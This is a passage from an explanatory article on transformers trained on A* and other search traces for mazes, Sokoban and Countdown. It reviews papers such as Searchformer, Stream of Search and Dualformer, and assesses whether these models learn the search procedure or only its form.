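# Transformers Trained on Search Traces: What Kind of Search They Learn

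## What is a search trace, and what could a transformer learn from one?

A search algorithm solves a problem by trying sequences of moves until one reaches the goal. A search trace is a record of the steps the algorithm takes, including dead ends, written as a sequence of tokens (the words, numbers and symbols that a language model reads and writes). Since 2022, several research groups have trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, on search traces from mazes, box-pushing puzzles and arithmetic games. Given a new problem, a model trained this way writes what looks like a search trace, followed by its answer.

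These models are useful for research because the experimenter knows the correct procedure. Nobody needs their answers, since simple conventional programs solve the same puzzles easily. When a large commercial model produces pages of reasoning in English, no one can say exactly what the correct reasoning would have been, or where the model departed from it. But for A* (pronounced "A-star", a standard pathfinding algorithm from 1968), a short program can replay the written record and find the first illegal step. Experiments can therefore investigate whether a network has learned to search or only to write as if it were searching.

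### How search works

A search problem consists of states, moves that lead from one state to another, a start and a goal. In a maze, the states are the free cells, and a move is a step to a neighbouring free cell. In Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, a state is the set of numbers still available, and a move replaces two of them with their sum, difference, product or quotient. The number of possible move sequences grows quickly. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, count four operations for every pair of numbers, so a puzzle with four numbers has 24 options for the first move, 12 for the second and 4 for the third, which gives 1,152 ways to play it out.

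Most classical search algorithms run the same loop. They expand one state at a time, which means generating every state one move away. States that have been generated but not yet expanded are kept on the frontier, also called the open list, and expanded states are kept in the closed set. At each step, the algorithm takes a state off the frontier. If that state is the goal, the search ends. Otherwise, the algorithm adds it to the closed set and puts its new neighbours on the frontier. The algorithms differ in which frontier state they take next.

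A 3×3 maze from *Beyond A∗* (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) is enough to show the difference. The paper uses it to introduce Searchformer, a transformer trained on A* traces. The start S is at (0,2), the goal G is at (1,0), and walls (#) fill (1,2) and (2,0).

```
y=2    S    #    .
y=1    .    .    .
y=0    .    G    #
      x=0  x=1  x=2
```

Breadth-first search takes the state that has been in the frontier longest, so it looks at every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on. In this example, it looks at (0,1), then (0,0) and (1,1), then the goal, which is three moves from the start. When all moves count equally, the first plan (sequence of moves from start to goal) it finds is a shortest one. But the search spreads in every direction, including away from the goal.

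Depth-first search takes the newest frontier state instead, so it follows one path as far as it goes. Suppose it moves from (0,1) to (1,1), then to (2,1) and (2,2), which is a dead end. The search then backtracks, meaning it resumes from an earlier state, here (1,1), which is one step from the goal. In a larger maze, it could find a long plan first and stop there.

For each state n on the frontier, A* computes f(n) = g(n) + h(n), where g is the cost of the path from the start to n, and h is a heuristic, an estimate of the cost from n to the goal. It then expands the state with the lowest f-value. For mazes, the usual heuristic is the Manhattan distance, which is the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls. For the start cell above, that is |0 − 1| + |2 − 0| = 3.

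Walls can only lengthen a route, so the Manhattan distance never exceeds the true remaining cost, and f is a lower bound on the cost of any plan that extends the path found so far. When A* takes the goal off the frontier, h is zero there, so f equals the cost of the plan it has found. Every state left on the frontier has an f-value at least as high, so no plan that continues from one of them can be cheaper. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) gives a stricter condition called consistency, which requires that h fall by no more than the cost of the move from one state to the next. The Manhattan distance on a grid satisfies that too. The guarantee depends on the rule A* uses to choose states, so it doesn't extend to a search that visits similar cells in a similar style but chooses them some other way.

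### Nine rows of A*

Lehnert and colleagues turn a run into training data by logging two operations. A `create` row records that a state enters the frontier, and a `close` row records that it moves to the closed set. Each row has five tokens: the operation, two coordinates and two costs, with a "c" in front of each cost to distinguish it from the coordinates. On the maze above, A* can produce the following nine rows, which list g before h, the order Valmeekam and colleagues use.

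| Row | Tokens | g | h | f | Frontier afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create 0 2 c0 c3` | 0 | 3 | 3 | (0,2) |
| 2 | `close 0 2 c0 c3` | 0 | 3 | 3 | empty |
| 3 | `create 0 1 c1 c2` | 1 | 2 | 3 | (0,1) |
| 4 | `close 0 1 c1 c2` | 1 | 2 | 3 | empty |
| 5 | `create 0 0 c2 c1` | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0,0) |
| 6 | `create 1 1 c2 c1` | 2 | 1 | 3 | (0,0), (1,1) |
| 7 | `close 0 0 c2 c1` | 2 | 1 | 3 | (1,1) |
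| 8 | `create 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1,1), (1,0) |
| 9 | `close 1 0 c3 c0` | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1,1) |

The plan follows as four more rows: `plan 0 2`, `plan 0 1`, `plan 0 0`, `plan 1 0`.

After row 6 the frontier holds (0,0) and (1,1), both with g = 2, h = 1 and so f = 3. A* doesn't specify which to close first, so the implementation needs a tie-breaking rule. This run closed (0,0). After row 8, (1,1) and the goal are tied, and the run closed the goal. If the search had closed (1,1) at row 7, it would have found a different plan of the same length and created the cell (2,1), with f = 5, on the way. Depending on how ties are broken, the trace for this maze has nine, ten or eleven rows.

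Ties are common in big mazes as well. A step towards the goal raises g by one and lowers h by one, so f doesn't change, and whole regions of cells can share the same f value. Lehnert and colleagues built two kinds of dataset that differ in how A* breaks ties. In one, it uses a fixed rule, so each maze has exactly one correct trace. In the other, it breaks ties at random and also shuffles the order in which it generates neighbours, so a maze can have many correct traces, some shorter than others.

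A trace can easily contain errors even when its rows look fine. The first version of the Searchformer paper, from February 2024, prints a trace for this maze that no correct run of A* could produce, because it creates (1,2), which the prompt lists as a wall, and never creates (0,0). Trace validity means that a program replaying the written trace finds every step legal under its rules.

Even a valid trace omits part of the search. Before each `close` row, A* has to work out which of the created states remain open, compare their f-values and pick the state with the smallest, but the trace records only the state it picked. The trace also omits the parent links, which show the cell from which A* reached each new cell and which A* needs to produce the final plan. For Countdown, Gandhi and colleagues deliberately left some steps out. Their traces include the current state, the goal checks and the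 backtracking, but leave the heuristic and the pruning of bad branches implicit, because they thought a model would then be more likely to form its own abstract version of them, which later training can improve. In both cases, a model that reproduces traces faithfully must do part of the search without writing it down.

### What next-token training rewards

The models learn by predicting the next token. During training, the model receives the prompt, which lists the start, the goal and the walls, together with the correct sequence up to some point. It assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss for that position is −log p(correct next token | prompt, tokens so far). Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. After training, the model generates a sequence by drawing a token from its predicted probabilities, appending it, and predicting again until it produces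 an end marker. If it writes a wrong cost in row 40, that cost becomes part of its input for row 41, whereas in training the earlier rows were always correct.

The loss doesn't measure whether the plan works or whether it follows from the trace. It weights every token equally, and in the 3×3 example 45 tokens belong to the trace and 12 to the plan. *Dualformer* (Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that trains on traces with parts randomly removed, reports that Searchformer's traces average more than 1,500 tokens in 30×30 mazes, so the plan's share there is even smaller. A model can lower the loss by learning A* or by learning any other regularity in the data that makes the tokens predictable.

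The model produces each token in one forward pass, a single run through its fixed number of layers (six in the smallest of Lehnert and colleagues' models, sixteen in the largest). Each layer works on the results of the layers before it, so one pass can chain only so many dependent steps, however hard the maze is. Writing tokens loosens this limit, because a later pass can start from a result already in the text and take it through all the layers again. The rows also serve as a memory, since a cost that the model has written stays available to every later pass.

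The second benefit is more limited if the written tokens carry no information about the maze, because the network then can't use them to pass results back to its first layer. The extra passes allow more parallel computation, but not longer chains of dependent steps. That might still help, so a network could conceivably gain from writing a trace whose content is irrelevant to the answer.

A solution-only model trains on the same problems with the traces removed. It writes the plan straight after the prompt, so it must work out the right first move from a list of walls with almost no room for intermediate computation. Lehnert and colleagues found that trace-trained models produce optimal plans more often, even with a tenth of the training examples. They argue that the solution-only model must find direct correlations between maze and plan, many of them spurious, while the trace-trained model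 can compute the plan as it writes. This explanation is plausible, but it assumes that the model uses the trace to compute the plan, which the accuracy gap alone can't establish.

Training on the record of a search predates Searchformer. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, came to it from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's recorded behaviour. The standard method, behavioural cloning, fits the expert's action a directly to the situation s, that is, p(a | s). But when the expert is itself a search algorithm, its intermediate computations x are there for the taking. Procedure Cloning fits both together:

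p(a, x | s) = p(x | s) · p(a | x, s)

For mazes, the expert was breadth-first search, and x was a series of grid-shaped arrays showing the search spreading out until it reaches the goal, then tracing back to find the first move. On maze layouts not seen in training, Procedure Cloning reached 100% accuracy, compared with 0% for behavioural cloning. Yang and colleagues also applied the method to robot manipulation and to games. In the games, the expert was Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations by sampling them. They think the method teaches an agent how and why to act as well as what to do.

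In their maze model, each array depended only on the array before it, and the action depended only on the last array, so the network had to get its answer from the simulated search. A transformer like Searchformer can attend to both the trace and the original list of walls while it writes the plan, and neither the architecture nor the loss determines which of the two it uses.

### Three hypotheses

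The most straightforward interpretation, which we call the procedure hypothesis, is that a trace-trained model has learned the procedure itself. At each row, it does what A* would do by making the same comparison. Lehnert and colleagues lean towards this hypothesis for their models when they write that Searchformer "robustly follows the intermediate steps" of a conventional planner.

Another possibility, the shorter-search hypothesis, is that the model does search, but with a shorter, heuristic method of its own. For example, it might have learned that certain wall patterns tend to enclose dead ends, and so skip cells that A* would have checked. Su and colleagues remark that Searchformer, though trained on complete traces, writes shorter ones that sketch the search. Lehnert and colleagues make a bolder claim about a version that they retrained on its own shorter successful outputs (a method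 known as bootstrapping). They argue that this model no longer imitates A* and has found a new way to plan in fewer steps.

The form-only hypothesis is that the model has learned what a trace looks like (`create` before `close`, neighbouring coordinates, costs that change by one) but finds the answer some other way, perhaps from resemblances between the new maze and the training mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues come closest to this view. They write that their model "internalizes the style of the algorithm without acquiring its underlying mechanisms." Their evidence comes partly from problems harder than those in training and partly from training on swapped traces, where each problem keeps its right answer but carries another problem's trace.

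The table lists what each hypothesis, in its pure form, predicts. In an "edit", an experimenter changes a row the model has already written and lets the model continue from there.

| Hypothesis | Harder problems | Altered traces | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Success holds up as the search gets longer, apart from accumulated slips; correct plans come with valid traces | Swapped traces in training remove the benefit; an edit changes the rows and the plan that follow | The network represents the frontier and its f-values, and changing them changes which state it closes |
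| Shorter search | Success holds up where the rule of thumb fits, and drops on layouts where it misleads | Swapped traces remove the benefit here too; an edit changes the plan if it touches a state the model relies on | The network represents candidate states, but ranks them by something other than f |
| Form only | Correct plans and valid traces come apart; success depends on resemblance to the training problems | Swapped traces cost little; an edit leaves the plan as it was | No frontier affects the plan; the plan may be readable before the trace is finished |

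These predictions are less clear-cut in practice, for example on harder problems. A model could learn A* exactly and still make an error on one row in a thousand. A trace of 100 rows would then be flawless about 90% of the time, and a trace of 1,000 rows only 37% of the time. So a decline on long problems doesn't by itself refute the procedure hypothesis. How steep the decline is, and whether the plan fails when the trace does, matter more.

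Swapped traces have a different weakness as evidence, because testing them means training a separate network. If a network trained on mismatched traces does well, correct content isn't necessary for the benefit, but a network trained on correct traces may still use that content. Editing a trace as the model writes it is a more direct test because it intervenes on the model in question. Finding a representation of the frontier inside the network proves little until someone shows that the plan depends on it, because the model might need the frontier only to predict the next row of the trace.

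Mixtures are possible, and perhaps likely. To write a `create` row, a model mostly needs local facts, such as which cells are adjacent, whether one of them is a wall, and whether it has come up before. To write a `close` row, it has to compare all the nodes on the frontier. A model could work out `create` rows exactly and choose `close` rows by rule of thumb. It could follow A* in mazes like those it trained on and write traces that only look like A* in other mazes. It could also write a correct trace but take the plan directly from the prompt, and a program that replays the trace would not detect this.

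## How well does a transformer imitate A* on new mazes and puzzles?

Lehnert and colleagues first trained transformers to imitate A*, then retrained one of them on its own shorter traces. They reserve the name Searchformer for the retrained models, but only the first stage tests imitation.

Each training example in that stage consists of the prompt, the trace and the plan, in that order, except that examples for solution-only models leave out the trace. The networks are encoder-decoder transformers. The encoder reads the prompt once and turns each token into a vector. The decoder then writes the response token by token, using those vectors and everything it has already written. The maze models have 15, 46 or 175 million parameters (15M, 46M and 175M below). They start from random weights, and their training data contains no English text.

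To make a maze, Lehnert and colleagues turn a random 30–50% of the cells into walls, pick a start and a goal at random, and run A*. They keep the maze if the shortest plan is at least as long as the maze is wide. Their training sets contain between 50,000 and a million mazes. They reject duplicates, so every maze in the test set is new to the model.

Their other domain is Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares called docks. The worker can't pull a box, so one push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. A state includes the positions of the worker and both boxes, and a row of the trace looks like `create worker 2 3 box 2 4 box 3 4 c0 c3`. The heuristic adds up the Manhattan distance from each box to its closest dock. In the example that Lehnert and colleagues print, A* needs 2,583 tokens of trace to find a 12-move plan. Some Sokoban traces ran to almost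 100,000 tokens, more than the GPUs could hold in memory, so the dataset includes only sequences of up to 10,000 tokens, which leaves out the puzzles on which A* has to search the longest.

### One exact answer, or one good plan in 64

When A* breaks ties by a fixed rule, each problem has only one correct output, so Lehnert and colleagues can grade a model by exact match with the output of A*, counting even one wrong token as a failure.

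This test is severe for a trace-trained model and slightly unfair to a solution-only model. The 3×3 maze from the previous section has two shortest plans, one through (0,0) and one through (1,1), and A* returns whichever its tie-breaking rule leads to. A solution-only model fails if it writes the other plan, even though that plan is just as short. To match A*, it would have to work out the results of the tie-breaks from the list of walls, whereas a trace-trained model has already written them down by the time it reaches the plan.

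When A* breaks ties at random, a problem can have more than one correct output. To score models trained on these runs, Lehnert and colleagues sample 64 responses to each problem and count the problem as solved if at least one response contains a legal plan of the shortest possible length. This metric, which they call any-optimal-64, ignores the trace, so a model can pass even if what it writes before the plan is nonsense. Valmeekam and colleagues, who trained their own models on A* traces, found correct plans after invalid traces.

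Any-optimal-64 is also a lenient test of the plans. If a model finds an optimal plan with probability p on each independent attempt, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)^64, which is 96% for p = 5% and still 47% for p = 1%. The measure is defensible in practice, since a user could run a simple checker over the 64 plans and keep the shortest legal one, but the score then reflects the model and the checker together.

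On Sokoban, the smallest trace-trained model passes any-optimal-64 on 90.8% of the test puzzles, but only 56.3% of its individual responses end in an optimal plan. If it had a 56% chance on every puzzle, it would practically never fail 64 times in a row. Its success rate must therefore vary a great deal, from puzzles it solves nearly every time to puzzles it almost never solves. Lehnert and colleagues found that puzzles requiring more search steps are harder. Only 2.2% of the model's responses end in a plan that works but is too long, and in those cases its traces are much longer than those of A*.

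### Mazes

Lehnert and colleagues report that their trace-trained models write the correct trace and an optimal plan "with high probability", even though the sequences can run to thousands of tokens. Maze size and the amount of training data affect how often the whole output matches that of A*. *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction* (Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues, 2024) lists the exact-match scores of the Searchformer models trained on 100,000 mazes alongside those of its own model, which is trained without traces.

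| Model | 10×10 | 20×20 | 30×30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace-trained, 175M | 98.5% | 90.4% | 70.2% |
| Solution-only, 175M | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
| Solution-only, 15M | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Nolte and colleagues' model, 8M, no traces | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

The trace-trained model's score drops by 28 points from the smallest mazes to the largest, but even 70% is impressive for sequences this long. Su and colleagues report average trace lengths of 851 tokens for 20×20 mazes and 1,538 for 30×30 mazes, measured on models trained with random tie-breaking. If the traces here are similar in length, the 175M model makes about one mistake per 8,400 tokens in 20×20 mazes and one per 4,300 in 30×30 mazes. At a constant error rate, the longer traces alone would have lowered exact match from 90% to about 83%. The score fell further, to 70%, so each token is also harder to get right in a larger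 maze, at least for a model that has seen the same number of examples.

The solution-only models nearly match the trace-trained models in 10×10 mazes but score about 50 points lower in 30×30 mazes. More training data narrows the gap. With a million training mazes, the 175M solution-only model matches the worst of the trace-trained models, but with 100,000 or fewer it does badly, and even the 15M trace-trained model beats it by a wide margin. Adding parameters helps the solution-only models little when data are scarce. Among the trace-trained models, at least under any-optimal-64, size matters only with the smallest training set, 50,000 mazes.

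Lehnert and colleagues describe this as a tenfold saving in training data. The saving holds if one counts mazes but disappears if one counts tokens, because a sequence with a trace is on average more than ten times as long as one without. It is fairer to say that a trace provides more useful training signal per maze. Lehnert and colleagues designed the format so that the next token is always predictable from the tokens before it, which turns one very hard prediction, the first move of the plan, into hundreds of easier ones.

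Su and colleagues trained 15M-parameter models on 100,000 mazes of each size with random tie-breaking and tested them on 1,000 new mazes. They report how often at least one of 64 plans was optimal, and how often at least three were.

| Maze size | Trace-trained, 1 in 64 | Trace-trained, 3 in 64 | Solution-only, 1 in 64 | Solution-only, 3 in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 94.6% | 90.1% | 72.0% | 68.9% |
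| 20×20 | 98.3% | 95.5% | 56.3% | 52.0% |
| 25×25 | 95.2% | 85.7% | 39.7% | 34.7% |
| 30×30 | 93.3% | 82.4% | 30.0% | 26.0% |

The trace-trained model does worse on 15×15 mazes than on 20×20 mazes, which suggests that differences of a few points between training runs don't mean much. The gap between the trace-trained and solution-only models is far larger. Requiring three optimal plans lowers the trace-trained model's score by 11 points in the largest mazes, so on about one maze in nine it passed because of one or two lucky samples. The solution-only model's score drops by four points. Its score is lower to begin with, but it also produces fewer than two different correct plans per maze on average, so repeated sampling mostly gives the same plan.

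Lehnert and colleagues, like Su and colleagues, train a separate model for each maze size in the two tables and test it on mazes of that size. The falling scores therefore show that larger mazes are harder to learn from a fixed number of examples, but not how well a model trained on small mazes would do on large ones.

### Do the solution-only models fail for lack of a trace?

Nolte and colleagues' model, in the last row of the exact-match table, complicates the case for training on search traces. It has 8M parameters and was trained without them, yet it beats the 175M trace-trained model at 20×20 and 30×30. It differs in its training objective, which is to fill in hidden tokens rather than always predict the next one. The hidden share varies at random from none to all, so the model often has to predict steps far from any visible ones. At test time, it writes the path one token at a time,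 like the others.

Nolte and colleagues argue that ordinary next-token training does little to teach a model to look ahead. During training, a solution-only model is always given the correct path so far, and it can often guess the next step by continuing in the same direction. It can therefore get most steps right without learning which way to go at important junctions.

The comparison with Searchformer is not controlled. Nolte and colleagues took the Searchformer scores from Lehnert and colleagues' earlier work and trained their own model for up to 3,000 passes over the 100,000 mazes. Searchformer made about 64 passes, judging by the batch size Lehnert and colleagues list. Nolte and colleagues' model also had to match only the path, while a trace-trained model that got the path right but made an error in the trace would count as wrong.

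A better-matched test used a different kind of maze, with only one route between any two cells. It compared 8M-parameter models trained on the same mazes, either to predict the next token or to fill in hidden tokens, with the learning rate tuned for next-token prediction. On 30×30 mazes, the model that filled in hidden tokens found 93.8% of the paths, and the next-token model found 18.8%.

Nolte and colleagues' model shows that a small transformer can learn to write shortest paths straight from the list of walls, so the poor scores of the solution-only models are at least partly due to next-token training. This weakens one argument for the procedure hypothesis, namely that traces help so much that a transformer must need to write out a search to solve these mazes, and that the trace-trained models must therefore be using theirs. The trace may help mainly by giving next-token training something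 easier to learn from.

### Sokoban

The advantage of traces is much smaller in Sokoban. Lehnert and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 puzzles, with three training runs per model, and tested it on the same 200 new puzzles. In the table, a puzzle counts as "solved" if at least one of the model's 64 plans works, and as "optimal" if at least one is as short as possible. The errors are standard errors, and the last column gives the percentages as numbers of puzzles.

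| Model | Solved | Optimal | Optimal, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solution-only, 45M | 90.3 ± 1.0% | 86.8 ± 0.3% | 174 |
| Trace-trained, 45M | 92.5 ± 1.0% | 90.8 ± 1.6% | 182 |
| Solution-only, 175M | 95.7 ± 0.2% | 90.0 ± 0.8% | 180 |
| Trace-trained, 175M | 95.2 ± 0.9% | 93.2 ± 1.0% | 186 |
| Solution-only, 757M | 96.5 ± 0.1% | 92.2 ± 1.2% | 184 |

The gap between the two 45M models is 4 points, or eight puzzles, with a combined standard error of about three puzzles. At 175M the gap is about six puzzles, with a combined standard error of two to three. Both gaps are around two and a half standard errors, which would be fairly convincing with many training runs but is only suggestive with three. The standard errors cover only variation between runs. A different set of 200 puzzles could easily shift any of these scores by another four puzzles or so, although all the models would probably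 shift in the same direction.

Lehnert and colleagues also compare models of different sizes, but the data don't support a ranking. The 45M trace-trained model beats the 175M solution-only model by fewer than two puzzles and loses to the 757M one by about three. The 175M trace-trained model beats the 757M solution-only model by two. These differences are all within the error. Enlarging the solution-only model from 45M to 757M adds 5.4 points, more than a 45M model gains from traces, though Lehnert and colleagues call the improvement marginal. When any working plan counts, the 175M solution-only model does at least as well as its trace-trained counterpart.

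Su and colleagues repeated the comparison at the smallest size with 1,000 test puzzles. In 64 attempts per puzzle, the trace-trained model found at least one optimal plan for 92.9% of the puzzles, against 86.8% for the solution-only model. That gap of 61 puzzles is too large to blame on the choice of puzzles. But when they required three optimal plans, the scores were 84.4% and 83.4%, and when they required three working plans, optimal or not, the solution-only model led by 90.0% to 89.0%. In Sokoban, the trace-trained model's lead comes largely from puzzles that it solves only once or twice in 64 attempts.

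One likely reason for the small gap is that a model has less to work out in these puzzles. Their plans are among the shortest in any of the datasets, and the board's interior is only 5×5 cells. If no two objects share a cell, there are about 300 million ways to place the two extra walls, two docks, two boxes and the worker. A 30×30 maze has far too many possible wall layouts to enumerate. The same 100,000 training examples therefore cover a much larger share of the possible Sokoban puzzles, and a solution-only model may solve more new ones because they resemble puzzles it has seen.

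### What an exact copy proves

An exact copy of an A* trace on a new maze is strong evidence that the model keeps track of the frontier in some way, at least well enough to write the trace. The model can't have looked the trace up, because the maze wasn't in the training data, and with so many possible mazes even a close match is very unlikely. Imitating the style of a trace wouldn't be enough either. An average 30×30 trace has about 300 rows, and every `close` row must name the one state that A* would take next, with ties broken by the same rule. Sokoban can't provide this evidence because its traces break ties at random.

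A model could reproduce A* perfectly on these mazes without being able to find the smallest of many numbers. Every move costs one and changes the Manhattan distance by one, so f either stays the same from one cell to the next or rises by two, and the frontier never holds more than two different f-values at a time. The model would only have to learn to finish all the states at the current value before starting on the others. That rule would no longer be enough to reproduce A* on a grid where moves have different costs.

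Even if a transformer reproduces an A* trace exactly, it may not be using the trace to find the path. Nolte and colleagues found that a transformer can learn to find the path from the maze's walls alone.

The test mazes also come from the same generator as the training mazes, with the same size, the same range of wall densities and similar trace lengths, so a model could score well on them with a method that works only under those conditions. This happened with Dualformer, which Su and colleagues trained on traces with parts removed. Its training mazes were 20×20 with 30–50% walls, and it solved every test maze of that kind. On mazes with 10% or 20% walls it solved none out of 50, although A* works the same way with any number of walls. Su and colleagues suspect that the prompts were too short for the model. Listing the walls of a 20×20 maze takes 360 tokens at 30% density but only 120 at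 10%, and the model had never seen a prompt that short. It did much better on rectangular mazes, solving at least 73% at every shape tested. Searchformer was trained differently, so it might not fail in the same way.

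## What does a model learn from a mixture of depth-first and breadth-first searches?

The A* models in the previous section each imitated one algorithm, and with fixed tie-breaking every maze had one correct trace. In Stream of Search, Gandhi and colleagues trained a single transformer on Countdown traces from twelve different searches. The prompt gives the numbers and the target but doesn't specify which search to run. Because there is no single correct trace to compare against, it is harder to tell which search the model has learned, if any.

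### One notation for twelve searches

Gandhi and colleagues put depth-first and breadth-first search into the same notation by breaking a search into components. These include the current state, the goal, the queue of unexplored states, the choice of which state to explore next, backtracking, the goal check, the heuristic, and pruning (discarding states that look unpromising). The heuristic and pruning are implicit in the traces, so pruned states never appear.

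The twelve strategies combine two algorithms with two heuristics. The sum heuristic measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target, and the multiply heuristic measures how far that sum is from the nearest factor of the target. Depth-first search drops any state whose heuristic value exceeds the target, and using it with each heuristic gives two strategies. Breadth-first search keeps only the best b children of each state, and using five values of b (1 to 5) with each heuristic gives the other ten. With b = 1 it follows only the most promising move at each level, while with b = 5 it can hold 25 states after two moves.

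All of these searches can miss a solution because they sometimes discard the branch that contains it. Gandhi and colleagues chose imperfect strategies on purpose and generated 500,000 traces, of which 57.1% reach the target. They kept the failed searches in the training data.

### A depth-first trace by hand

*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace small enough to follow by hand. The Stream of Search depth-first generator, using the sum heuristic, produces the trace for the target 10 and the numbers 2, 3 and 5. Node #0 is the starting state, and #0,1 is its second child.

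| Step | At node | Operation | Numbers left | What the search does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | #0 | 2 × 5 = 10 | 3, 10 | Creates #0,0 and moves there |
| 2 | #0,0 | 3 + 10 = 13 | 13 | Misses the target, returns to #0,0 |
| 3 | #0,0 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 7 | Misses, backtracks to #0 |
| 4 | #0 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 5, 6 | Creates #0,1 and moves there |
| 5 | #0,1 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 11 | Misses, returns to #0,1 |
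| 6 | #0,1 | 6 − 5 = 1 | 1 | Misses, backtracks to #0 |
| 7 | #0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 5, 5 | Creates #0,2 and moves there |
| 8 | #0,2 | 5 + 5 = 10 | 10 | Reaches the target |

Step 1 already produces a 10, but it leaves the 3 unused, and Zhang and colleagues' version of Countdown requires using every number. The training data for a solution-only model would include only steps 7 and 8.

Each time the search returns to a node, the trace repeats that node's numbers and the operations that led to it. The model can therefore find what it needs for the next calculation a few tokens back, instead of reconstructing the state from much earlier text.

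The reasons for the search's choices are harder to recover. The trace omits 3 × 10 = 30, presumably because 30 misses the target by 20, which is above the pruning threshold of 10. The search then tries the states (3, 10), (5, 6) and (5, 5) in that order, even though the formula that Gandhi and colleagues give for the sum heuristic scores them 3, 1 and 0, where lower is better. The order would make sense if the program instead averages each number's distance from the target, which gives 3.5, 4.5 and 5. The trace doesn't include the scores, so the model has to infer the ranking from the order in which branches appear.

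Three numbers allow 12 × 4 = 48 complete sequences of operations, and the search above completes five of them. The four-number puzzles that Gandhi and colleagues use allow 1,152. Alliot and Vanaret's *(The Final) Countdown* gives the general formula n!(n − 1)!2ⁿ⁻¹, which comes to 46,080 for five numbers. These are maximums, since the game uses whole numbers and many divisions aren't allowed. With five numbers, a trace can run to 60,000 tokens, far more than the 4,096 the Stream of Search model can handle.

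### Twice the score, but many more tries

Gandhi and colleagues trained two transformers from scratch, each with 250 million parameters, for the same number of steps. The trace-trained model learned from the 500,000 traces, 285,501 of which reached a correct solution. The solution-only model learned from a correct solution to each of the same 500,000 problems, including those the searches had failed to solve.

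On 10,000 new sets of numbers, the trace-trained model solved 51.27% of the puzzles and the solution-only model solved 25.73%. The trace-trained model also solved 49.00% of another 10,000 puzzles whose targets never occurred in training, so it can't depend much on memorised ways to reach particular targets. Its score is slightly below the average of the twelve solvers, but the comparison favours the solvers because ordinary code does their arithmetic, while the model has to predict the result of every operation.

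The comparison between the two models is uneven because the trace-trained model can make many attempts at a puzzle in one trace, while the solution-only model writes only one path. A puzzle counts as solved if a correct path appears anywhere in the output. When the trace-trained model succeeds, it has explored 75 states on average.

*To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) corrected for this by letting a solution-only model sample many answers until it had used as much computation as the trace-trained model. The paper tested 17-million-parameter models on four-number Countdown, and all the traces came from depth-first search with the sum heuristic. At equal computation, the solution-only model consistently did better and needed fewer than ten attempts for most problems. But the trace-trained model did better on Sudoku, and the gap shrank or reversed on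 a version of Countdown with deeper search trees.

Much of the 25-point gap in Stream of Search could therefore come from the extra attempts. Making them is still a real ability, because the model has to recognise a failed attempt and start another without outside help, whereas repeated sampling needs a separate checker to pick out the correct answer. But the gap doesn't show that traces teach a model to choose better moves. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the model trained without dead ends reached solutions after fewer wrong attempts than the model trained with them.

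The trace-trained model keeps track of its nodes well. Gandhi and colleagues report a state exploration error rate of 0.8%, which their appendix gives as 0.008 errors per trace. They count an exploration error when the model jumps to a node that has no parent. Arithmetic errors are far more common, at 2.2 per trace. Each one can spoil the rest of its branch, since the later steps start from a wrong number.

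However, a low exploration error rate is weak evidence about a model's search strategy, because a model that jumped between existing nodes in an arbitrary order would make no exploration errors. Identifying the strategy requires comparing the model's choices with those of the solvers.

### Measuring resemblance to the solvers

Gandhi and colleagues make this comparison in two ways. The first, alignment of correctness, measures whether the model and a solver succeed on the same problems. It is the Pearson correlation between their results, with each problem marked as solved or unsolved. It equals 1 if they solve exactly the same problems and is near 0 if one's successes don't help predict the other's.

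Alignment of states visited compares the traces themselves. If A and B are the sets of states that the model and the solver visit on a problem, the score is

|A ∩ B| / max(|A|, |B|),

averaged over all problems. The model's highest score is 0.57, with depth-first search using the sum heuristic. Its lowest is 0.27, with breadth-first search using the same heuristic and keeping five children per state. Alignment of correctness shows a similar pattern, and the model generally resembles the solvers that use the sum heuristic more than those that use the multiply heuristic. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to rely mainly on any one strategy from its training data.

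The state scores are difficult to interpret because they depend partly on trace length. Each score is divided by the size of the larger set, so a trace with 40 states can't score above 0.4 against a trace with 100, even if the longer trace contains all 40. Qin and colleagues found that breadth-first search produces longer traces as it keeps more children, so the low score against the widest search may partly reflect a difference in length.

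The score also doesn't depend on the order of the visits, which is the main difference between depth-first and breadth-first search. If a puzzle has no solution and neither search prunes anything, both visit every state and their overlap is 1. In Stream of Search, the two searches visit different states because they prune differently and stop when they reach the target.

Conversely, two depth-first searches can overlap very little. Suppose a model solves the puzzle above by trying 2 + 3 = 5 first and then 5 + 5 = 10. It visits three states, counting the start and the final 10, and all three appear in the printed trace. The printed trace contains nine states, so the score is 3/9, or 0.33. The score is low because the model ranked the first moves differently, even though it searched depth-first without an error.

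Correlated successes don't by themselves show that two searches are related. Some puzzles are easy for every strategy and others are hard for all of them, so even unrelated searches will tend to succeed and fail on the same puzzles.

### Blend, switch or noise

At least three kinds of model could produce a top score of 0.57. The model might blend the strategies, for example by exploring some branches depth-first and others breadth-first within one trace. It might use depth-first search on some puzzles and breadth-first search on others. Or it might always attempt depth-first search and execute it badly.

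Next-token training favours switching. Each training trace follows one strategy from beginning to end, so the best possible predictor would work out which strategy it is looking at. Its prediction for the next token x would be

p(x | trace so far) = Σₖ p(k | trace so far) · pₖ(x | trace so far),

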